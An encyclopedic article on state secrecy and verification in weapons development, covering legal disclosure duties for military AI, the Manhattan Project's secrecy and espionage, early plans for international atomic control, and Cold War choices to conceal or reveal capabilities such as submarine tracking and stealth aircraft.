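# Secrecy in state development of advanced AI and verification of military programmes

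## State secrecy, verification and what the law makes governments disclose

State secrecy in weapons development is the practice by which a government hides a weapons programme from its rivals, and often from its own public and most of its own officials. Governments have hidden atomic bombs, aircraft, codebreaking and germ weapons. Military biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence raise the issue again, above all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Whether a government can hide such a capability until it deploys it is a separate question from whether the law allows it to. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years although a treaty forbade it. Conversely, a state may be legally free to keep quiet about a project that its rivals can see from orbit.

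### Existence, capability and use

Secrecy of existence means hiding that a programme exists at all. Most of the world learned of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, only when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945.

Secrecy of capability means hiding what a known programme can do. China's military work on AI is publicly known. In early 2025, for example, the state-owned firm Norinco showed a combat vehicle running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Outsiders know less about how well such systems work. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes a Brookings Institution judgement from 2020 that the maturity of China's capabilities "cannot be assessed with high confidence". That judgement is now several years old, and outsiders' doubt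 does not prove concealment. The Chinese armed forces may not know how good these systems are either, because they have never been used in combat.

Secrecy of use hides how a state has used a capability. Grantland and colleagues report that US forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has confirmed what Claude did in the operation, and Anthropic declined to discuss details. They also call this the first use of AI in a classified American operation, but that is hard for outsiders to establish because any earlier use would also be classified.

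A government rarely wants all three kinds of secrecy at once. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail or to bring them more harm than benefit, so a weapon can deter only adversaries who have heard of it. A clandestine capability, by contrast, loses much of its value once the adversary knows of it. For example, an enemy who discovers a hidden way into its computer network will close it. AI could serve either purpose, so one cannot tell from the technology how much a government will want to hide.

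### How outsiders check

Monitoring is collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. Photographing a new building by satellite is monitoring, and concluding that the building breaks a treaty is verification. Verification is therefore possible only where states have made an agreement, however closely they monitor each other.

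National technical means are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state uses to monitor others without their help. They reveal little about what happens inside buildings. On-site inspection addresses this by letting foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. If the rules cover only declared facilities, a state can cheat at undeclared ones, so some treaties add challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at another party's request. Challenge inspection is meant to find covert projects, which are programmes that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement, or from its rivals where no agreement exists. States that reject all of these methods may still agree to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

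Verification is harder for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A missile silo has one purpose, but a vaccine plant or a data centre has several. Inspectors in a data centre might count the chips and estimate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and still not know whether the model will design drugs or pick targets. Dual use also makes breakout easier, meaning a move from permitted activity to a banned capability before others can respond, because a state may already have the plant, chips and staff for civilian reasons.

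The transparency–security trade-off is that access which proves a state's compliance also exposes things an enemy could exploit. The more inspectors need to see to be convinced, the more the state risks by letting them in. Scholars have modelled this dilemma formally, and Iraq's dealings with its inspectors illustrate it.

### A duty to review, but not to publish

The law of armed conflict would be a natural place for a duty to disclose new weapons, if one existed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins with the "study" of a weapon. Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes this to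 mean a review at the design stage, further reviews during prototyping and testing, and in any case one before the government signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than take the seller's word.

All of this happens inside the government. Lawand writes that a state has "no obligation" to publish the substantive findings of a review or to share them with other states. Under Article 84 of the Protocol, it has to share only its review procedure with the other parties. A government can therefore comply in full by announcing that it has a review committee, without disclosing what the committee has reviewed.

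Even that modest duty has produced little disclosure. When Lawand wrote, only six states had given the ICRC the instruments that set up their reviews: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they conducted reviews under ministry instructions but did not share those instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews, compared with more than 170 parties to the Protocol, and infers that many parties probably neglect the obligation. This is plausible, but the count covers only states that have disclosed their reviews. Buchan also reports that states tend to conduct reviews in secret and often classify the results, and that some observers doubt whether the reviews are rigorous or happen at all.

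Some governments are more open. According to Lawand, most American review reports were unclassified and available under the Freedom of Information Act, and Sweden, Belgium and Australia also had access laws that covered their reviews. But these laws exempt information whose release would harm national security, and that exemption would probably cover a decisive new weapon.

The Protocol also does not bind the United States, which has the most advanced frontier models but is not a party. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and, as Buchan records, "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Buchan argues that every state must still conduct some kind of review, because Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to ensure respect for humanitarian law. But by his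 account, the review need only happen before a weapon reaches the battlefield and need only check compliance with humanitarian law, so the duty would not cover a system still in the laboratory.

AI makes it harder to say what a state must review. The American policy covers "weapons or weapon systems". Article 36 is wider because it includes "means" of warfare, which Buchan understands as equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. He includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that sift data to propose people and buildings as targets, even though human officers make the final decision. His test excludes software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. A general-purpose model could meet the test or fail it, depending on what it is used for.

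Lawyers also disagree about when an AI system counts as new. Buchan would require a fresh review whenever the state's obligations under international law change or the system changes materially, for instance when a state modifies software that guards its own networks so that it can pursue attackers into their networks. He sees no need for continuous review, but Australia's defence department wants to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with cyber weapons for guidance on systems that keep learning. Solving these problems would help a government that wants to obey the law but not its rivals, because even the strictest Article 36 review gives information about a weapon only to the government conducting the review.

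### Declarations under arms treaties

Arms control treaties compel disclosure, but only of what they cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that produced them and certain civilian chemical plants. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which include accounting for their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to provide an inventory of their warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectorate.

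No comparable treaty exists for military AI, so no state has to declare a military model, the data centre that trained it or the training compute. The current talks do not aim to create such a requirement. A UN-backed group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2017. When the group met on 31 August 2026 for the last session of its mandate, ICRC (2026) was still listing elements for a future binding instrument. Its additions would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. They would restrict what a state may field but would not require it to report what it is developing. A review conference in November is due to decide what happens next.

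On military AI more broadly, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in the SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe many of the 2025 conversations as exploratory. The UN Secretary-General encouraged states to consider transparency and confidence-building measures, but this does not bind them. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on the subject, with the United States and Russia among the five against. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might have offered an independent view, but its mandate covers only non-military uses.

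Voluntary declarations have not filled the gap. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 calls for military AI that is transparent to, and auditable by, "their relevant defense personnel", as quoted by Grantland and colleagues. This transparency is towards a state's own staff. At the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the closing document, but the United States and China did not.

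### The military exemptions in AI law

Civilian AI law could conceivably expose a military programme. Companies build most frontier models for civilian customers, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the providers of such models.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, expressly excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever "type of entity" carries out the activity. A private contractor therefore has the same exemption as a defence ministry. The word "exclusively" gives little basis for applying the Act to military uses of dual-use models, because recital 24, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, says that when armed forces take a system from the civilian market and use it for military purposes, that use falls outside the Act. Research and development before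 release is also exempt, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms, so a model that never leaves the laboratory would fall outside the Act even without the military exemption.

An essay on Verfassungsblog argues that the exemption may be narrower than it looks. Other laws still apply, a future court ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law, and national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. This seems a serious point about police or border agencies, but it applies much less to a weapons laboratory, whose work is clearly a matter of national security.

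The Council of Europe (2024) is blunter in its Framework Convention on AI and human rights: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council's own Statute, so it reflects an old limit on the organisation and is little evidence of what governments might have conceded on AI. Article 3(2) separately allows a party not to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions.

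Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". That description is a little too strong, partly because the article misquotes the clause as protecting "national interests" rather than "national security interests", and partly because the clause sets conditions. However, the clause does not require governments to show anyone that they meet those conditions.

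### Classification and special access programmes

Where international law does not require disclosure, each state decides what to release. States usually withhold information by classifying it, which means that officials mark it as secret and the state can punish people who pass it on. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see classified information, people must have a security clearance and need the information for their work. If officials consider these controls inadequate, they can create a special access programme, which has stricter controls than the classification level normally requires. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programmes while protecting their details (secrecy of capability)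 and refuses to confirm that others exist (secrecy of existence). It may report on the most sensitive programmes only to a few senior members of Congress. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a breach of the law, but outsiders can hardly check whether officials comply because they cannot see the documents.

### Is there any general duty to disclose?

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that no rule of international law limits a state's armaments except rules the state has itself accepted. The ruling concerned how many weapons a state may hold, and freedom to hold weapons does not strictly imply freedom to keep them secret. Still, a duty to announce weapons that a state is free to build would need a separate legal basis.

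The most likely sources of a duty to disclose are all narrow. The UN Security Council can order a particular state to declare its weapons, as it ordered Iraq in 1991, but the order binds only that state. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, comes closer to a general duty. Under it, governments agree to show one another new types of major weapons, such as tanks and combat aircraft. But they can wait up to a year after deployment begins, and the commitment is political, not legally binding.

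Human rights law provides another exception. In *Roche v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had failed to give a former soldier a proper way to learn what gas tests at Porton Down, its chemical and biological defence laboratory, might have done to his health. This duty to disclose facts about secret military research could matter for biotechnology with human subjects. But the state owes it to the people it exposed, and the tests in *Roche* had taken place about four decades before the ruling.

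None of this creates a general duty to disclose weapons development. A state that builds a banned weapon breaks the law whether or not it hides the weapon, and may break it again by omitting the weapon from a declaration that a treaty requires. But a state ordinarily breaks no international rule by keeping silent about a weapon that no treaty covers, which includes most military AI today.

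## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

No treaty covered atomic bombs in 1942. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran under General Leslie Groves from that year, is the standard example of a state hiding a weapon until its first use. The project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Historians usually estimate that its workforce peaked at roughly 125,000 people in 1944.

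The project spent most of its money on making the explosive. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. The Army built separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and reactors at Hanford in Washington State. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bombs.

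### Keeping the secret

Groves relied above all on compartmentation, which meant people learned only what their jobs required. Young women at Oak Ridge adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium, and nobody told them what the machines did. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, and censors read the mail. The main sites were remote, fenced and guarded.

The government did not control the press and had to treat it differently. In June 1943 Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors to print nothing about "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum) or anything equivalent. Editors mostly complied, but every newsroom in the country also learned from the request which subject was sensitive.

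The Army had to deceive Congress to hide the project's cost, because Congress votes on all federal spending. It buried the money in general accounts. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few leaders of each chamber only in 1944, and those leaders secured the funds without telling other members. Shortform's *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress*, which summarises a New York Times podcast, reports that one innocuous budget item hid $800 million.

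Despite the secrecy, Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the project's official history, cited in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Those officers had unusual independence. A history of counter-intelligence hosted by FAS describes how Major John Lansdale had each regional Army command choose an officer who reported directly to him, bypassing the commanding general. Lansdale also ran a partly hidden investigative group that in practice answered to Groves.

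### Who did not know

Nearly all of Congress learned of the bomb when the public did, from Truman's announcement. By then the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret among Washington politicians and journalists, and a few newspapers had printed hints.

Truman had known about the bomb for less than four months when it was first used. As a senator he led a committee on waste in war spending, and in 1943 Stimson persuaded him to stop asking about Hanford. He then served as vice-president without learning what Hanford was for. Stimson mentioned the new explosive to him on 12 April 1945, the day Roosevelt died, and gave him a full briefing on 25 April. Truman therefore had almost no time to question plans that others had been making for years before he had to decide on the bomb's use.

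Japan had no warning of the attack. At first, German physicists whom the British were holding in a country house refused to believe the news.

The Soviet Union, however, had known about the project for years. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret project. Efforts to hide the capability had revealed the existence of the work to a reader who knew the field. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, notes that American physicists had started withholding their papers voluntarily before the Army took over.

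Spies gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, was already passing information to Moscow when he reached Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered to help the Soviets a few months later. Neither knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check one man's account of the plutonium bomb against the other's. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power, Stalin already knew of the project and hardly reacted.

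American officials did not know how badly their secrecy had failed, since a government has no good way of estimating the leaks it has not found. The project's internal history, written in 1944, stated that quick investigation had stopped the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this passage from a page that the government declassified only that year. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, and Hall's role became public in the 1990s.

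Fuchs and Hall worked at Los Alamos, where compartmentation was weakest. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists there discuss one another's problems, because he thought they could not design a bomb otherwise. Tighter rules might have limited what the two men could pass on, but would probably have delayed the weapon. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. A common estimate is that espionage saved the Soviets only a year or two, because they still had to find the uranium and build the industry.

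### Decisions in a closed circle

In July 1942, at a small meeting of theorists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found faults in the assumptions. Further calculation showed that the burning gas would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it, and physicists still accept this. But the fullest surviving report on the question, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. The report found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, though it recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

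A handful of people therefore accepted a risk on behalf of everyone alive, and few of the project's own workers knew that it had been raised. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not give him a firm assurance about the same risk. Both groups worked in secret, so they could not compare their calculations.

Compartmentation also created safety hazards. Los Alamos physicists who visited Oak Ridge found workers storing enriched uranium in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. The workers did not know this because the Army had not told them what the material was. Oppenheimer had to insist that the plant's managers learn enough physics to store it safely.

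Fear of a German bomb had persuaded many scientists to join the project. German officials, however, had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort, mainly because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The following month Moe Berg, a baseball player turned American agent, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, the scene that opens *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025). Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that a German bomb was close, but he did not fire.

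This news hardly spread. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress "to the last day of the European war". Evidently they had not heard, or had not believed, what the Army had found out half a year earlier. Joseph Rotblat, who had heard the news, left Los Alamos in December 1944.

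Secrecy seems to be only part of the reason the project kept going. An opinion piece on Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent, but almost everybody kept working after May 1945, when they all knew that Germany had surrendered. Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Earlier news about Germany might have led more scientists to leave, as Joseph Rotblat did, but probably not enough to stop the work.

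### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, briefed its staff on the committee's findings the next day. The physicist James Franck and six colleagues finished their reply on 11 June.

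Franck and colleagues argued that keeping American results secret could protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic science was common knowledge and Soviet physicists understood it. Controlling the supply of uranium would not work either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some, and building more bombs than anyone else would not protect against a surprise attack. That left international agreement, and they thought lack of trust was a bigger obstacle to it than lack of desire. Other countries would be unlikely to trust one that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

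The Franck Report also gave some less well-known advice. If agreement proved impossible, the United States should delay even a demonstration, so that other countries would join the race late and "on the basis of guesswork". This was an argument for more secrecy, although the report had just said that secrecy could not last. It acknowledged the difficulty, warning that leaks might start the race anyway and that the discovery of a secret programme would arouse distrust.

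Franck took the memorandum to Washington on 12 June. Four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June. There is no good evidence that Truman ever read the memorandum. Project officials inked out one full sentence and altered others before its release in 1946. The memorandum had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and the censor changed "million" to "thousand". The censor's figure was nearer the truth, since the rocket carried about a ton of explosive and the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons.

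Secrecy confined this debate to a few dozen people, none of whom could appeal to voters or Congress. A wider debate would probably not have changed the outcome. A Gallup poll taken days after the bombings found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb, although Franck and colleagues had expected them to disapprove of such a weapon, as they did of poison gas.

### The first plan for international control

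Franck and colleagues had outlined two ways to verify an agreement, either rationing uranium ore so tightly that nobody could make a bomb or allowing unlimited production and accounting for every pound mined. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked a board of consultants to develop a more complete plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. Their work became *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, officially the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946).

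The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply, and unanimously rejected it. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material are nearly the same activity, so inspectors would have to follow every stage from the mine onwards and judge what each plant was for. They would need to know as much as the people they inspected, because nobody can look for a device based on a principle of which "one has never heard". A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants also objected that inspection would expose industrial secrets, an early statement of the transparency–security trade-off. The work would be too dreary to attract good people. A country that suspected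 its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still run safe reactors and do other research under licence. The report kept inspection, but mainly to look for illicit mining. Banning national separation plants would also simplify the inspector's job. Any such plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

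Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that violators must face punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would hand over its knowledge and give up its bombs in stages, as the control system came into operation. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months and settle the controls afterwards. It also insisted on keeping the veto.

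According to Wu, these positions hardly changed in the negotiations that followed. The UN commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet test. Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while only the Americans had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check for a hidden Soviet programme, and Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Wu also criticises the American side for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet government needed.

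Franck and colleagues had feared that wartime secrecy would ruin the chance of agreement. Hiding the bomb from Stalin, an ally, cannot have helped. But his spies had told him about the project before Hiroshima, and he probably wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

### Born secret

While these talks were going on, Congress made atomic secrecy permanent. The government had published the basic science in August 1945 in the Smyth report, which also marked the limits of what scientists could say. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or using that material for power. Such "restricted data" was secret without an official having to classify it, and stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it.

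Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. As written, the rule applies even to a private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books. The maximum penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to harm the United States was death. Congress kept the rule when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The main court test came in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

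### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Politicians and AI executives often invoke the Manhattan Project, and some propose a secret state AI project modelled on it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. One of her examples is a 2024 recommendation by a congressional commission on China for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. She wants to give the US government time to deal with the technology's many dangers.

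The record supports her suspicion of the racing language. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which dropped out in the project's first year, but secrecy kept many of the scientists from finding out. The project then gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear weapons that lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union, which had been spying on the project throughout, tested its own bomb.

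Gibbons also compares an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of a few companies, who can each decide to release an AI model. She notes that a released model does its damage later, through whoever misuses it, but she finds the analogy useful as a warning about power in so few hands. The analogy fits the Manhattan Project less well, because the order of July 1945 let commanders drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman did not require his express approval until 10 August, after Nagasaki. An AI company's decision might be closer to the judgement about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, where a few experts assessed a danger to everyone and outsiders could not check their reasoning.

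Other critics point out that the bomb was a state project and AI is mostly a private one. Companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but the Army was their only customer and decided what to do with the product, so the contrast largely holds. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, adds that governments can track nuclear materials far more easily than the components of AI. This is also a fair point, since control of uranium was central to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Yet that plan failed even though uranium was traceable, which suggests that traceable materials are not enough to secure international control.

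The Army mainly hid the bomb's engineering, its factories and the fact that it worked. Franck and colleagues insisted that the basic science was already common knowledge. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore exaggerates the difference when it contrasts the secluded wartime laboratories with AI, which it says rests on known mathematics and a wide network of firms.

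The historian Tooze (2026) objects in *Against historic normalization* that people find historical analogies comforting because they already know how the story ended. This is a good objection to the popular account of the Manhattan Project, in which brilliant scientists win the war, but it is weaker against the full history, in which spies penetrated the project and the plan for international control of atomic weapons collapsed.

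In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a different lesson from the nuclear age. They argue that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than reaching international agreement. The United States passed its domestic law on atomic energy before any international agreement on control, and the law's secrecy rules cut even Britain off from nuclear information, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb.

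## Cold War weapons that were hidden and then revealed

The United States hid the atomic bomb until it used it in August 1945, so the bomb could not deter anyone before then. That hardly mattered in the middle of a war, but during the Cold War both superpowers mainly wanted to prevent one, and secrecy became harder to justify. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for a Washington defence think tank, quotes President Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth: "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning one the government does not acknowledge. But once an enemy learns of a weapon, it can start working on a defence.

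### Green and Long's theory

Most weapons, such as tanks, remain effective after an enemy learns about them. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) studies the exceptions, which it calls clandestine capabilities. By its definition, countermeasures can sharply reduce the military value of such a capability, usually because it exploits a weakness that the enemy can repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of alleged American efforts to use cyber and electronic means to disable North Korean missiles before launch.

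An enemy would probably not believe a government that claimed to have such a capability without proving it, but proof may show the enemy what to repair. Most scholars had therefore assumed that states would keep these capabilities secret. Green and Long think this is too simple, and that whether a state keeps a capability secret depends on when it is deciding.

In a major war, a state will use whatever capabilities it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability might make the enemy back down. But the enemy can repair the weakness it exploits and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the state has meanwhile secured a lasting gain. Green and Long see the most value in revealing capabilities during long peacetime competition, when a state can influence what its rival builds.

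Even in peacetime, they expect a state to reveal a capability only under certain conditions. One is that the capability is not unique. Their article's summary says it "can potentially be duplicated", meaning that the owner has other ways to do the same job, not that a rival could copy it. The other is that the owner doubts the adversary can respond with countermeasures. A state can therefore safely reveal a replaceable capability that the adversary would need years to counter, but will hide an irreplaceable one that the adversary could counter quickly. Long said the mixed cases are less clear in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode on the article.

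Green and Long give an American example of each extreme. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s to interfere with the Soviet command system, including its control over nuclear forces. The United States did not hint at it to Moscow, apparently because Soviet engineers could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released its recordings of Soviet air defence radio after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The recordings exposed Soviet lies about the incident but also revealed that the Americans were listening. However, the Americans had other sources, and changing the radio procedures and encryption would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

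### Tracking Soviet submarines

The theory's main test is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The US Navy was very good at this in the 1960s. Officials valued the tracking as a unique source of warning that Moscow was preparing for a major war. They also expected the Soviets to make quieter submarines fairly soon if they learned how easy the existing ones were to track. Both considerations favoured concealment, and officials kept the capability secret.

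Moscow found out anyway from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets in the late 1960s and later recruited others. According to Long, the Soviets then radically changed their submarine programme, building missiles with a much longer range so that the submarines could stay close to home, protected by other Soviet forces. The Americans needed years to recover some of their ability to find them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes a more gradual change, in which longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy follow an old preference for defence while Western tracking methods improved. On that account, the spies probably mattered less.

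By the 1980s American officials believed Soviet shipbuilders would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, however much they knew about American methods. Chiefs of Naval Operations began speaking publicly about the restored capability, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that they could not climb it.

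*Conceal or Reveal?* presents this history as confirmation of the theory. The history fits the theory, but it covers only one country's decisions about one capability. The officials' confidence also seems to have been partly misplaced, because the Akula attack submarines that entered Soviet service in the mid-1980s were much quieter than Western analysts had expected.

A bigger gap is that the theory explains what governments choose to reveal, but Walker gave Moscow the most important information in this case without his government's knowledge. Long told International Security that he and Green had tried to include a state's ability to protect its secrets but never found a satisfactory way.

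### The stealth aircraft

The shapes and materials of stealth aircraft make them very hard to detect by radar. The Pentagon became interested in them after ground defences destroyed many attacking aircraft in Vietnam and in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. It started the research fairly openly and classified it later. *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975, within a year of the first studies, that the Pentagon was paying companies to work on a stealth aircraft.

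On 22 August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". Mahnken writes that the announcement shocked the programme's managers. President Carter was running for re-election and under attack for cancelling the B-1 bomber, so he had a reason to show that something better was coming. The project would also soon need budgets too large to hide. Neither reason had much to do with how well the Soviets could respond.

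Brown did not disclose that Lockheed was already building an operational aircraft, the F-117. It first flew in 1981, and the Air Force declared it ready for operations in October 1983, at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it to bomb Libya, but Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to expose it. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988, two days after the presidential election. The Reagan administration had waited until after the vote because it had accused Carter of using stealth for electoral advantage in 1980.

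Twelve days later, on 22 November 1988, the Air Force publicly displayed the larger B-2 bomber, which first flew in July 1989. The B-2 programme had officially ranked security above performance, schedule and cost, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the price. Even so, the FBI discovered in 1981 that a contractor's engineer had sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar, and in 1984 it arrested another engineer on a charge of trying to sell them B-2 secrets. Members of Congress worried that the Pentagon was using classification to avoid scrutiny. The Air Force responded in June 1986 by publishing a fact sheet that included the programme's total cost.

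By the time of these unveilings, the United States had good evidence that the Soviets could not respond quickly. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, had spied for the Americans until 1985. That year an American intelligence estimate concluded that stealth aircraft could penetrate Soviet defences for at least another decade. Admitting that the aircraft existed was therefore fairly safe, as Green and Long's theory would suggest.

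The Americans also kept hiding how stealth worked. According to Green and Long, they apparently fed Soviet spies false technical information mixed with enough truth to show that stealth was real. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. The deception may have helped, but this account relies partly on claims by one of the people who planned it, and the Soviets might have failed anyway. More generally, Holmes argues that a state can reveal what a weapon does while concealing its technical details. For example, a navy can show that it can hit ships from a certain distance without explaining how its missile finds them.

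### What disclosure cost Moscow

Mahnken argues that governments should sometimes reveal capabilities to provoke a response, especially an expensive and useless one. He calls this selective disclosure. Stealth looked well suited to it because the Soviet Union already spent about 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence, and money spent on radar could not go to offensive weapons.

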